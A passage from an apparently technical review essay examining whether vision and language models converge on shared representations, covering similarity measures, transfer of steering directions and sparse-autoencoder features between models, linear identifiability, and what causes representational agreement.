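CKA is high because it mostly reflects the few strongest patterns of variation in each representation. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only the strongest patterns. With the top three, RSA between images and text was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker ones back. Models of the same kind agreed about the weaker patterns, so those patterns aren't just noise.

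Koepke and colleagues sum this up by saying that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise fine structure differently. The table doesn't fit that summary perfectly. If the models differed only in fine detail within categories, the third row should be lower than the second, but it is much higher.

One possible explanation is that nearly all pairs of images in the collection come from different categories. RSA over all images therefore mostly measures agreement on comparisons such as whether a given husky is closer to a given taxi or a given bus. The models may agree fairly well on how the average husky relates to the average bus, and on which huskies resemble each other, but disagree on how individual huskies relate to images in other categories. If so, the labels "coarse" and "fine" are too simple, and agreement may be weakest for unusual members of a category.

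Longer captions improved agreement between images and text only up to 100 to 250 words, where it was still well below the ceiling. Information missing from the captions, such as whether a dog is a stray, explains some of the gap. But when captions run to several paragraphs, it is more plausible that the language model has the relevant information and arranges it differently than the vision model does. This isn't conclusive, since even 500 words leave out most of what a photograph shows.

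*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports neighbour overlap above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models, using 1,024 items with clean, human-written captions. That is about twice the highest score Huh and colleagues had reported, and higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which OpenAI trained specifically to match pictures with text. Pairs of models of the same kind scored around 0.5. Poor captions therefore probably lowered Huh and colleagues' score a good deal, although with 1,024 items the overlap still mostly concerns broad categories.

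In the same study, agreement on the Wikipedia items was strongest in the models' later layers, but never in the final one. Reducing the language models' vectors from between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions to around 100 preserved most of the agreement, while much stronger compression destroyed it. What the vision and language models share seems to occupy a small part of the space, but more than two or three dimensions.

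### Do better language models still agree more with vision models?

The hypothesis predicts that agreement will grow as models improve, so the trend matters more than how high agreement is today. Huh and colleagues found that trend in language models current in 2024. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with 55 language models, including many newer ones. They fitted a line relating the original models' benchmark scores to their overlap with DINOv2, then used it to predict the overlap of newer and stronger models.

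The usual measure of such a prediction is R², which is 1 if the line predicts perfectly, 0 if it does no better than guessing the new models' average overlap for each one, and negative if it does worse. For two measures of ordinary language ability, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued. For four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, it was between −1.75 and −0.58. The newer models did much better on these benchmarks than the old ones, but did not have the higher overlap the line predicted.

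Leaving out models that had later been trained to follow instructions or reason at length did not restore the trend, although that training could have pulled their representations away from those of vision models. The vision model could also be the bottleneck, because a language model's representations can't match distinctions that are missing from DINOv2's. Koepke and colleagues got the same result with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they haven't tested what happens when vision and language models improve together.

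*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes the flattening to poor captions. It correlated 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with their overlap with a newer vision model. The correlation was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions. It was 0.26 on another set of short captions, which could easily be chance.

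The correlation was still 0.59 when a language model shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length wasn't the reason. The correlation was 0.73 for a test of school science questions, but there was no significant correlation for a test of school mathematics. This makes sense if the models share knowledge about the visible world, because arithmetic doesn't require knowing what things look like.

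These results conflict less than they appear to. Koepke and colleagues tested whether a line fitted to old models predicts new ones. The other study measured the correlation between capability and overlap across a group that includes both weak older models and strong recent ones. That correlation could be positive even if overlap climbs steeply among the weak models and levels off among the strong ones. Settling the matter would require running the extrapolation test on clean captions.

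Both sides also compared each item's ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand items. When Koepke and colleagues searched a million Wikipedia items instead, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared. It came back when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the items. Even if models do keep agreeing more as they improve, the evidence so far concerns broad categories.

The trend can also depend on small choices in the analysis. Language models often have a few vector entries with extremely large values, which Huh and colleagues limited before comparing models. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a family of language models in several sizes, Shi and colleagues found that the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap was 0.84 with this limit and −0.92 without it. Limiting extreme values is reasonable, since otherwise a handful of entries would determine which vectors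 are neighbours, but it is concerning that a step few readers would notice can reverse the trend.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items they represent as close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two differences between the similarity scores. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so if the trend towards convergence disappears under CKA, either difference could be responsible.

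To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. In our example, the vision model's tree links husky to wolf, wolf to poodle, poodle to taxi and taxi to bus. The language model's tree links poodle to husky, husky to wolf, wolf to taxi and taxi to bus. The trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5.

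On the same 204 pairs of models, the shared part of the trees generally grew with capability, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then counted a shared link only to the extent that the models agreed on its length. Under a lenient rule, neighbours and trees both kept more than 80% of their scores. Under a much stricter rule, neighbours kept 5.8% and trees 5.5%, and the trend with capability flattened. They concluded that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

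Under the strict rule, a link whose lengths differ by 5% counts for less than a hundredth of a perfect match. Few people would have expected an image model and a text model to agree that closely, and most uses of a shared concept wouldn't require it. The flattening of the trend is better evidence, because it shows that more capable models aren't even gradually moving toward the same distances.

The claim about global structure is harder to defend. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Both shared links in our example, husky to wolf and taxi to bus, are of this kind, as were about 88% of the shared links in the real models. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats the measurement of neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly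 all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links match more as models grow.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that calibration has ruled out global convergence, because searching for the best pair of layers before calibrating can understate how well the layers agree. Suppose that one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, and another has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.44. The highest real score is 0.50, from the first pair, but the highest score after shuffling is about 0.44, from the second. Calibrating one against the other gives about 0.11, whereas calibrating the first pair against its own chance level would give 0.44.

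If the highest chance level grows quickly with model size, calibrating against that level can erase or even reverse a real trend. Calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the first LLaMA family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, again limiting extreme values, the trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. Some families had only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend. Still, the fixed-layer result is a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question rather than a refuted one.

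The models disagree about which things are closer to which. If they ordered all distances the same way and differed only by an uneven scale, their neighbours and trees would match perfectly while CKA fell short. Shi and colleagues tested for this by looking for a rule that would convert one model's distances into the other's. Allowing any rule that preserves the order explained at most about a tenth of a percent more of the difference than a straight-line conversion did.

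### Categories and boundaries

For alignment, these results are most encouraging about concepts such as "animal" and "vehicle". Vision and language models trained separately distinguish the main kinds of things in similar ways, and this similarity remains after calibration and in larger collections. There is much weaker evidence that they draw the same boundaries within and around those kinds.

Among our five items, a cut-off at 6 separates animals from vehicles in both models. In the language model, a cut-off at 2 also separates the two dogs from everything else. In the vision model, the wolf lies between the husky and the poodle, so no cut-off can do this. A designer who wanted an AI to protect dogs, and checked only that the two models have similar scores, could easily end up with one that protects wolves but not poodles.

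A target such as wellbeing depends on boundaries of this kind. In the care home, wellbeing and the raters' approval differed in only 100 of 10,000 cases. Two models could agree perfectly about the other 9,900, disagree completely about those 100, and still have a neighbour overlap of 0.99. No pair of vision and language models comes anywhere near that score, and even if one did, we would have to check the 100 cases separately.

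Two models can share a concept even when their nearest neighbours overlap little, because an item's neighbours depend on everything the model represents about it. A vision model may place a husky next to a wolf in the same pose against the same snow, and still have a direction that reliably separates dogs from wolves. A similarity score averages over all such directions, so testing whether two models share a particular one requires taking it from one model and trying it in the other.

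## Whether directions found in one model steer another

To try a direction from one model (the *source*) in another (the *receiver*), researchers need a map between the two models' vectors. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Run both models on the same neutral texts and record the vector each assigns to every text at a chosen layer.
2. Fit a matrix M and a constant b so that M·h(source) + b comes as close as possible to h(receiver).
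3. Find the concept direction in the source, usually by subtracting averages.
4. Multiply this direction by M and rescale it to length 1.
5. Add a multiple of the result to the receiver's vectors while it runs, and measure how its output changes.
6. Repeat step 5 with the receiver's own direction for the concept, and again with a random direction.

Suppose both models have vectors with two entries, and the source model's direction from negative to positive reviews is (3, 4), as in the earlier example. Three neutral texts are enough to fit the map.

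| Neutral text | Source | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| C | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |

Going from text A to text B adds (1, 0) in the source and (0, −2) in the receiver. Going from A to C adds (0, 1) in the source and (2, 3) in the receiver. The source direction (3, 4) is three times the first change plus four times the second, so in the receiver it becomes 3 × (0, −2) + 4 × (2, 3) = (8, 6). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.8, 0.6).

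Suppose that adding (x, y) to the receiver's vectors raises the log-odds of positive words by x + 2y. The transferred direction, (0.8, 0.6), raises them by 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0. If the receiver's own direction, computed from reviews, is (0.6, 0.8), it raises them by 2.2, so the transferred direction has 91% of the effect of the receiver's own. A random direction such as (0.8, −0.6) lowers them by 0.4.

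Real vectors have thousands of entries and M has millions, so the fit is only approximate. Directions of equal length can also disturb a model to very different degrees, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at strengths that change the receiver's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

### Transfer within a model family

Models of different sizes from one developer usually share a vocabulary and much of their training data, so they are the easiest place to look for transfer. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between such models. Every language model stores an output vector for each token, and it scores how likely that token is to come next by multiplying this vector with the vector at the last layer. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the output vectors of 100,000 tokens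 in two models, which didn't require running the models on any text. They then applied the map to steering vectors from inner layers.

Researchers transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including flattery, short-sightedness and willingness to accept changes to one's goals, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. They then tested the larger model on questions with two possible answers, such as whether to take a million dollars today or a billion in a year. In most cases, the transferred vector changed the model's choices much as its own vector did. When a toxicity vector was transferred between sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, subtracting it usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the receiving model's own vector.

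Lee and colleagues suggest that a map between output vectors also works for inner layers because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so part of a change made at an early layer is still present at the last one. In one example, the tokens closest to a transferred direction for short-sightedness included "simpler" and "immediate". Lee and colleagues don't report what a random direction does, but a random direction would be unlikely to match the model's own vector on several different behaviours.

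*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* reports similar transfer from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version, using a map trained on ten million tokens of general text. When steered with a transferred direction for dogs, the larger model finished a sentence with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" instead of a remark about a new religion.

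The paper's numerical evidence is harder to interpret. The researchers steered the larger model with its own vectors and with transferred ones, and found that its preferences on multiple-choice questions correlated strongly between the two conditions. But both sets of answers come from the same model, so the correlation would be perfect if neither vector had any effect. The squared differences were also small, which is better evidence, although two weak vectors would produce small differences too. The method also adds the constant b to each transferred direction, although b should cancel out, so all the transferred directions share a component unrelated to the concept. The paper mentions that Oozeer and colleagues, in concurrent work, got mixed or negative results with similar maps.

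### German and Greek

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested their maps by joining two models. The early layers of one model process a text, the map translates the result, and the later layers of the other model complete the processing. They trained a map in each direction, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other.

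They measured the joined models' average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. The small GPT-2 alone scores 3.07 and the medium one 2.77. Starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gives 3.08, so the joined model is about as good as the small model alone. Starting in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and finishing in the 9-billion-parameter one gives 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The maps preserve a lot of information, but they clearly lose some even between models in the same family.

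Chen and colleagues then tried to make Gemma answer English prompts in other languages. For each language, they subtracted the average vector for English text from the average vector for its translation, and steered with the difference. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter model replied in the intended language.

| Language | Its own direction | Direction from the 2-billion model |
|---|---|---|
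| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Dutch | 9% | 53% |

Averaged over all twenty languages, the transferred directions succeed 22% of the time and the model's own directions 32%. Transfer works very well for some languages and fails for others, so hardly any single language shows a moderate loss like the average one.

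The results for French show that a direction taken from another model can work better than the receiving model's own. The smaller model's French direction works 83% of the time in the smaller model and 69% in the larger one, where the larger model's own direction almost never works. The larger model's own direction may have been badly estimated or applied at the wrong strength. A study that reports a transferred direction's effect only as a share of the effect of the receiving model's own direction could therefore make transfer look better than it is when that direction is poor.

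Each model has a direction that makes it answer in Greek at least 85% of the time, but the map doesn't convert the smaller model's direction into one that works in the larger model. Transfer generally worked better for languages that are common in the web text Chen and colleagues used to train the map. The map may have been trained on too little Greek, so a failed transfer does not show that two models lack a common concept.

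Steering the models to follow instructions about the format of a reply worked less well. Transferred directions sometimes matched the receiving model's own but never beat them, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format is the cause, because they computed these directions at the end of a prompt, just after the special markers that separate turns, and the web text used to train the map contains no such markers. Some of the instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples.

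### Models from different families

Sadeghi and Becker ran a harder test with Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, harder because the three developers trained their models separately and with different vocabularies. Sadeghi and Becker fitted each map on 12,800 pieces of text from Wikipedia, then transferred the truthfulness and sentiment directions both ways between each pair of models, for twelve combinations of concept, source model and target model.

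The transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiver's own direction. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiver's above-chance accuracy, a larger share than steering kept in eleven of the twelve combinations. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. Nine of the twelve combinations were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between these thresholds.

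The advantage of probes over steering is partly due to how Sadeghi and Becker measured accuracy. They used the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe separates the two classes by 3 standard deviations, and the transferred probe by only 2.1. The separation has fallen by 30%, but accuracy falls only from 98% to 93%, so the transferred probe keeps 89% of the original probe's accuracy above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separations instead, probes kept 65–79% of their original separation and beat steering in nine of the twelve combinations.

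Imperfect maps could also explain part of the loss in steering. The maps accounted for 48–70% of the variation in the receiver's vectors on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

Sadeghi and Becker included a random control for a further concept, "unknown". They steered the models toward saying "I don't know" on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The models' own directions raised the rate of such replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Transferred directions had 30–79% of the effect of the model's own direction, compared with 6–30% for random ones. The better transfers therefore clearly outperform random directions, but the worst may do little better.

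Murphy and Brostow tested transfer for many more concepts, using their directions for single words. Steering a model toward "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They checked whether a transferred direction reproduces this whole pattern of side effects. They used 17 language models from five families, fitting a rotation on 6,000 words and testing it on 300 others.

Halfway through the network, the side effects of the transferred and native directions on 2,499 other words had a rank correlation of 0.78. A linear map that could also stretch and shear the space reached 0.85, while a rotation fitted on wrongly paired words gave about zero. So the models are similar, in some detail, in how pushing them toward one word affects others. Much of this similarity seems to come from the output vocabulary, since a linear map fitted on the output vectors alone, much like the one Lee and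 colleagues used, gives 0.68.

A less flexible map can steer better. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), a rotation came within 5.6 points of native steering on a measure of faithfulness, averaged over layers, whereas ordinary linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results. This may be because a rotation has less freedom to fit noise in the data.

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes averaging a direction over several models before transferring it to a new one. The method describes each model's direction by its relation to a common set of anchor inputs, averages these descriptions, and rebuilds the direction in the new model from that model's vectors for the anchors. The new model needs no labelled examples of the concept. Averaging should remove the peculiarities of individual models, but it would keep any error they share.

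### Steering what a model sees

Murphy and Brostow also transferred directions from language models to models that process images, including Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. They gave it a picture made of two dog photographs side by side and added a direction, such as Llama's "elephant minus dog", to the vectors for one half. In 92% of tests with various pairs of objects, the model's answers placed the new object only in that half. Qwen3-VL's own directions produced this result in every test, and directions transferred through a wrongly paired map never did.

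Qwen3-VL's training on images paired with text could explain the result, so Murphy and Brostow tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text and only sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They fitted the map without the test categories or closely related ones. Directions from language models still raised the odds of the right category about twentyfold relative to the others, and the transfer was positive for all 437 pairs of classifier and language model. Transfer also worked from the classifiers to the language models.

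This is the most striking case of transfer so far, but the transferred directions had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own, measured on the logarithmic scale on which steering effects add up. About two thirds of the increase also went to related categories, so a direction for one kind of dog would mostly promote dogs in general. This fits the similarity scores, which suggest that vision and language models agree more about broad categories than about fine distinctions.

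Vision models trained without categories or captions did not show this agreement. When Murphy and Brostow attached a simple classifier to such models, the resulting directions matched those of language models less well than directions computed through randomised layers did. This kind of transfer may therefore require training that ends in named outputs.

### Shared features from sparse autoencoders

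All these experiments start from a concept that a researcher chose. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that finds directions without a chosen concept. It learns a list of thousands of directions and writes each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions *features*, and many respond to something recognisable, such as French text or the last comma in a list. If separate models had the same features, we could compare their concepts without choosing the concepts beforehand.

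Chen and colleagues transferred whole sparse autoencoders between models of the same family. The autoencoder left 21% of the variation in the vectors unexplained in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 42% after transfer to the larger one. Still, in Pythia, another family of language models, starting training from a transferred autoencoder instead of from scratch saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach high accuracy.

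To see which features transfer, researchers rewrote sentences to change the topic but keep the structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that responds to both versions is probably about structure, and one that responds to only one is probably about meaning. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while features of meaning tended to transfer very well or very badly. The concepts needed for alignment are about meaning, so average transfer is a poor guide to how well any one of them will transfer.

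A transferred feature can also gain a new role. One feature in the small GPT-2 reduced the activity of an attention head, a part of the network that gathers information from earlier tokens. After transfer to the medium GPT-2, it still reduced the activity of one head but increased the activity of another.

We should be careful about treating the features a sparse autoencoder finds in a model as the model's own concepts. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two autoencoders can learn different features from a single model, a mismatch between two models' features may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

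### When two models must be linearly equivalent

There is also a mathematical reason to expect linear maps between models. Consider two language models with the same vocabulary, whose vectors at the last layer both have d entries. For a text x, the source has the vector h(x) and gives token t the score uₜ · h(x). The receiver has the vector g(x) and gives the score vₜ · g(x). The probabilities of the tokens depend only on the differences between their scores. If both models give the same probabilities for every text, then for any token t and a fixed reference token 0,

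(uₜ − u₀) · h(x) = (vₜ − v₀) · g(x).

Now choose d tokens for which these difference vectors are linearly independent in each model. Writing the d equations together gives U h(x) = V g(x), where U and V are matrices with inverses. Therefore

g(x) = V⁻¹U h(x).

The matrix V⁻¹U is the same for every text, so a single linear map connects the two representations exactly. If the models also add a fixed bias to each token's score, the map also includes a constant, like the b in the transfer procedure. Roeder and colleagues published a theorem of this kind in 2021. Such results are called *linear identifiability* results because the outputs determine the representation up to an invertible linear map.

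The theorem requires the models to agree on every text, have the same vocabulary and width, and have enough variety among their output vectors. It also covers only the last layer, whereas most steering happens in earlier layers. Llama and Gemma don't share a vocabulary, and the two sizes of Gemma have different widths, so the theorem doesn't explain why directions transfer between them.

Almost identical outputs are not enough either. Suppose a model's last-layer vector is (a, c), with c always between −2 and 2, and the model can produce only "yes", "no" and one very rare word. Their scores are a, −a and c − 20, so the rare word always has a probability below one in 100 million. A second model could have the same a for every text but unrelated values of c. Nobody could tell the models apart by reading their outputs, but no linear map would recover one model's c from the other's vectors.

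This weakness matters for alignment because a model's ordinary outputs provide the least evidence about distinctions that rarely affect them. If wellbeing and the raters' approval differ only in unusual cases, two models could behave almost identically and still represent the difference in unrelated ways.

Murphy and Brostow add a reason why the map might be close to a rotation. Most language models rescale a vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. If all the vectors are rotated or multiplied by one number, the next layer can undo the change, but it generally can't undo a stretch along one axis. This makes the angles inside each model meaningful, but it doesn't imply that two separately trained models have the same angles. The angles do nearly match, and Murphy and Brostow conjecture that this is because the models recover the same relations from the same world.

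### Why successful transfer doesn't single out natural concepts

Suppose the linear map in the worked example is exact and connects the models' last layers, and both models always give the same outputs. Adding (x, y) to the receiver raises the log-odds of positive words by x + 2y, so adding (x, y) to the source must raise them by −4x + 8y. Adding the sentiment direction (3, 4) to the source therefore raises them by 20. The map converts this direction to (8, 6), before rescaling, and adding that to the receiver also raises them by 20.

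But the same is true of any other direction. The direction (1, 0) need not stand for anything a person would recognise, yet it lowers the log-odds by 4 in the source, and in the receiver it becomes (0, −2), which also lowers them by 4. A direction halfway between sentiment and the day of the week would transfer just as perfectly. If the models are linearly equivalent, directions transfer because the whole spaces match, so successful transfer is no evidence that a particular direction is natural.

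We learn a little more from transfer at inner layers, because steering can produce vectors that no text would produce. Two models that match on every text could still respond differently to those vectors. If a transferred direction has the right effect, the receiver's later layers probably use that part of the space much as the source's do. But this may be equally true of directions that nobody would call concepts.

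Real models are not linearly equivalent, so some directions transfer better than others, as German and Greek show. The directions that transfer best may be common ones rather than natural ones, because the fitting procedure favours directions that vary a lot in the texts used to fit the map. Ridge regression, which Sadeghi and Becker used, penalises large entries in the map, and this shrinks directions with little variation the most. Suppose that a common property of the texts has a variance of 9, a rare one has a variance of 0.25, and the penalty is 1 on the same scale. The map keeps 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the common property but only 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 20% of the rare one. A concept direction made of equal parts of both will point mostly along the common property after mapping.

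### Named concepts against random directions

A better test would carry both named concepts and random directions from the source through the same map, to see whether the named concepts transfer better. The controls in the experiments above don't make this comparison. Sadeghi and Becker chose their random direction in the receiver, so it shows that a push of the same strength isn't enough to steer the model. Murphy and Brostow's wrongly paired words show that the map has to match the right words. Both controls would give the same results even if every direction in the source transferred equally well.

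The researchers should choose random directions that match the named ones in how much activations vary along them across texts and in how much they change the source model's output. Most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions barely affect a model's output, so unmatched random directions would have little effect to transfer, and the comparison would unfairly favor the named concepts.

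A random direction also has no obvious counterpart in the receiver. The researchers could create one by dividing a set of reviews into two groups by coin toss, then subtracting one group's average from the other's in each model. This gives each model its own direction for the same meaningless grouping. They could then transfer the source's direction and compare its side effects with those of the receiver's, as Murphy and Brostow do for words. If sentiment directions scored 0.7 on this comparison and coin-toss directions scored 0.2, the models would match far more closely on sentiment than on arbitrary groupings. If both scored 0.7, the sentiment result would show only that the spaces match in general.

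The texts used to fit the map should be as unrelated to the concept as possible. A map fitted on reviews could learn to match the models' sentiment directions simply because sentiment varies so much in reviews, and it would do the same for any other property that varied as much. Sadeghi and Becker largely avoid this problem by using Wikipedia text, although its sentences still differ somewhat in tone. A stricter test would fit the map on code or tables of numbers, then check whether it carries sentiment better than coin tosses.

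Even if sentiment won easily, the models might agree on it only because they had all read the same reviews.

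## Whether the world or shared training causes the agreement

Two models might agree about sentiment because they were trained on the same reviews, because both are transformers, because both learned to predict the next word, or because diners really do leave restaurants pleased or annoyed. To separate these explanations, we can change one factor at a time and check whether the models still agree.

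### Changing one thing at a time

| What changes | If the world causes the agreement | If shared training causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data (new records of the same world) | Little change | Models agree mostly with others that had the same data |
| Architecture | Little change among capable models | Models agree mostly with others of the same design |
| Objective | Little change if both tasks need the same concepts | Agreement falls as the tasks diverge |

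If the world causes the agreement, training should increase it, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the world. Models should also agree most on inputs they handle correctly, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right.

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied data and task separately. Some pairs of models were trained on datasets that overlapped to different degrees, and others on the same images with different labels, so that one model might sort them by digit and the other by colour. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite this work as showing that overlap in data and overlap in task both cause similarity. That supports the shared-training explanation, but the world could also be a cause. Its effect would appear in any agreement that remains when the overlap is zero.

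The evidence on architecture is more limited. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models that read text from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. The three models' representations were more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5's when measured by CKA, and architecture predicted this similarity better than developer or data source did. Neighbour overlap didn't separate the two groups. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, so even the CKA result may not be due to architecture.

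Shi and colleagues prove, for two simple kinds of model, that training choices determine which forms of agreement recur when someone retrains a model from scratch. One kind is a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by a matrix to get a short code, then multiplies the code by a second matrix to rebuild the input. For example, suppose three items have the codes (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the second item is the first one's nearest neighbour. Another training run could double the first entry of every code and halve the weights that the second matrix gives it. The model would rebuild the inputs in the same way, but the second item would now be at (4, 0), so the third would be nearer to the first.

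Now suppose that training also penalises the squares of the weights. If the encoder multiplies the first entry by a, the decoder must multiply it by 1/a, and a² + 1/a² is smallest when a = 1. Both runs then settle on the same scale and the same neighbours. They agree because of the penalty, since the data and the world have not changed.

A more realistic experiment varies only the vision network in a *world model*, which predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several world models, each with a different vision network that stayed fixed during training. In each, a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learned to forecast the next image's features in one of five simulated tasks, such as crossing a maze or moving a rope. The vision networks included DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from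 captioned images), MAE (which learned to fill in missing patches) and ResNet (an older convolutional design).

Li and colleagues used the predictor attached to the smallest DINOv2 as a reference. Over ten epochs, or passes through the training data, the predictors attached to SigLIP and MAE came to share more neighbours with it in most tasks. After one epoch, the predictors mostly agreed less than the vision networks did. By the tenth, their agreement had often risen, generally without the predictors becoming more like their own vision networks, so they didn't simply inherit it from those networks.

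So training produced new agreement, but the predictors shared a design, an objective and a simulated world, and any of these could be responsible. The predictor attached to ResNet did not come to agree with the others. ResNet's architecture could be the reason, but ResNet was also trained differently, and its world model planned much worse, succeeding at a pushing task 26% of the time compared with 90% for the reference model.

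Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters between them. DINOv2 followed by SigLIP succeeded 90% of the time in the maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall. MAE followed by DINOv2 succeeded 74% of the time in the maze but only 2% in the wall task, where MAE's own world model had succeeded 56% of the time. Predictors that agree on many neighbours can therefore still be poor replacements for each other.

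### What networks share before training

Usama and Chang tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Their main results come from 14 of the models, which form 91 pairs. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between networks with the same architectures but random weights. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement between language models comes from architecture, and that training makes models less similar.

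They don't report the kind of correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues recommend. With 800 problems and 3,072 independent random entries per vector, a typical width for these models, CKA would be about 0.79 by chance. The chance level for real activations is lower, but it could easily differ between trained and untrained networks.

Neighbour overlap does not have this problem with width, and it is also higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). The finding that untrained networks agree more therefore still holds, though the CKA scores are a poor measure of how much more.

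The finding's implications are less clear. A network with random weights scrambles its input but tends to keep similar inputs similar. Given the sentences "The bank raised its rates", "The bank raised its flood walls" and "Lenders now charge more", untrained networks will probably represent the first two similarly because they share most of their words. A good trained model should represent the first and third similarly, at least in some layers. Two trained models may do this imperfectly and in different ways, so they may agree less overall than untrained ones while agreeing more about meaning.

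The 800 problems also came from four benchmarks, each with its own style. Networks could score well on either measure partly by grouping the problems by benchmark, which requires no knowledge of the world. A fairer test would remove from the trained models' similarities whatever the untrained networks' similarities can predict, then measure the agreement that remains.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained image classifiers from different random starts and measured their agreement after every epoch. Most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. The earliest layers agreed even before training, and training sometimes slightly reduced their agreement. Agreement also rose quickly in networks that learned without labels.

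Kapoor and colleagues infer that image statistics and architecture cause most of the agreement. They treat this as evidence against the contravariance principle, which holds that networks agree because a hard task has few solutions. If that were the main cause, agreement should keep growing as the networks approach a solution.

But one epoch of ImageNet is more than a million photographs, and a network can learn a lot about dogs and leashes from those while its accuracy is still rising. The result doesn't separate image statistics from the world either, because the world produces many of those statistics. In Huh and colleagues' derivation, the models share the statistics of which things occur together. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say when in the first epoch the agreement appears, and that their scores might miss later changes.

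### What the test inputs contribute

When researchers compare two models, they give both the same inputs. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that agreement comes from the attributes of those inputs. In their account, a model's vector for an object X is

f(X) = Σ mᵢ aᵢ + noise,

where the sum runs over the attributes that X has. Each model has its own direction aᵢ for an attribute and its own weight mᵢ for how much the attribute matters to X. The list of attributes that X has is the same for every model.

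Suppose a model represents a husky as animal, furry and pet, a wolf as animal, furry and wild, and a goldfish as animal, scaly and aquatic. If the attribute directions are perpendicular and there is no noise, the similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights on shared attributes. A model that weights each object's three attributes equally, at about 0.58, gives the husky a similarity of 0.67 to the wolf and 0.33 to the goldfish. A model that puts 0.9 on "animal" and 0.3 on each other attribute gives 0.90 and 0.81. The husky is nearer to the wolf in both models, but by a much smaller margin in the second. This would explain why neighbours match across models better than distances do.

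To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues extracted attributes with sparse autoencoders. Agreement between models was often higher for these attributes than for the original vectors. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the results to the same length also consistently increased agreement.

They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggests that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A word 100 times rarer would then have ten times the noise.

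Either explanation could account for the models' agreement on common words. Each model may need many examples to learn a real concept, or the models may have read many of the same sentences containing those words. Bangachev and colleagues also assume a shared list of attributes without explaining where it comes from. "Furry" could be on the list because many animals have fur, or because people often write about it.

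### Models of molecules and materials

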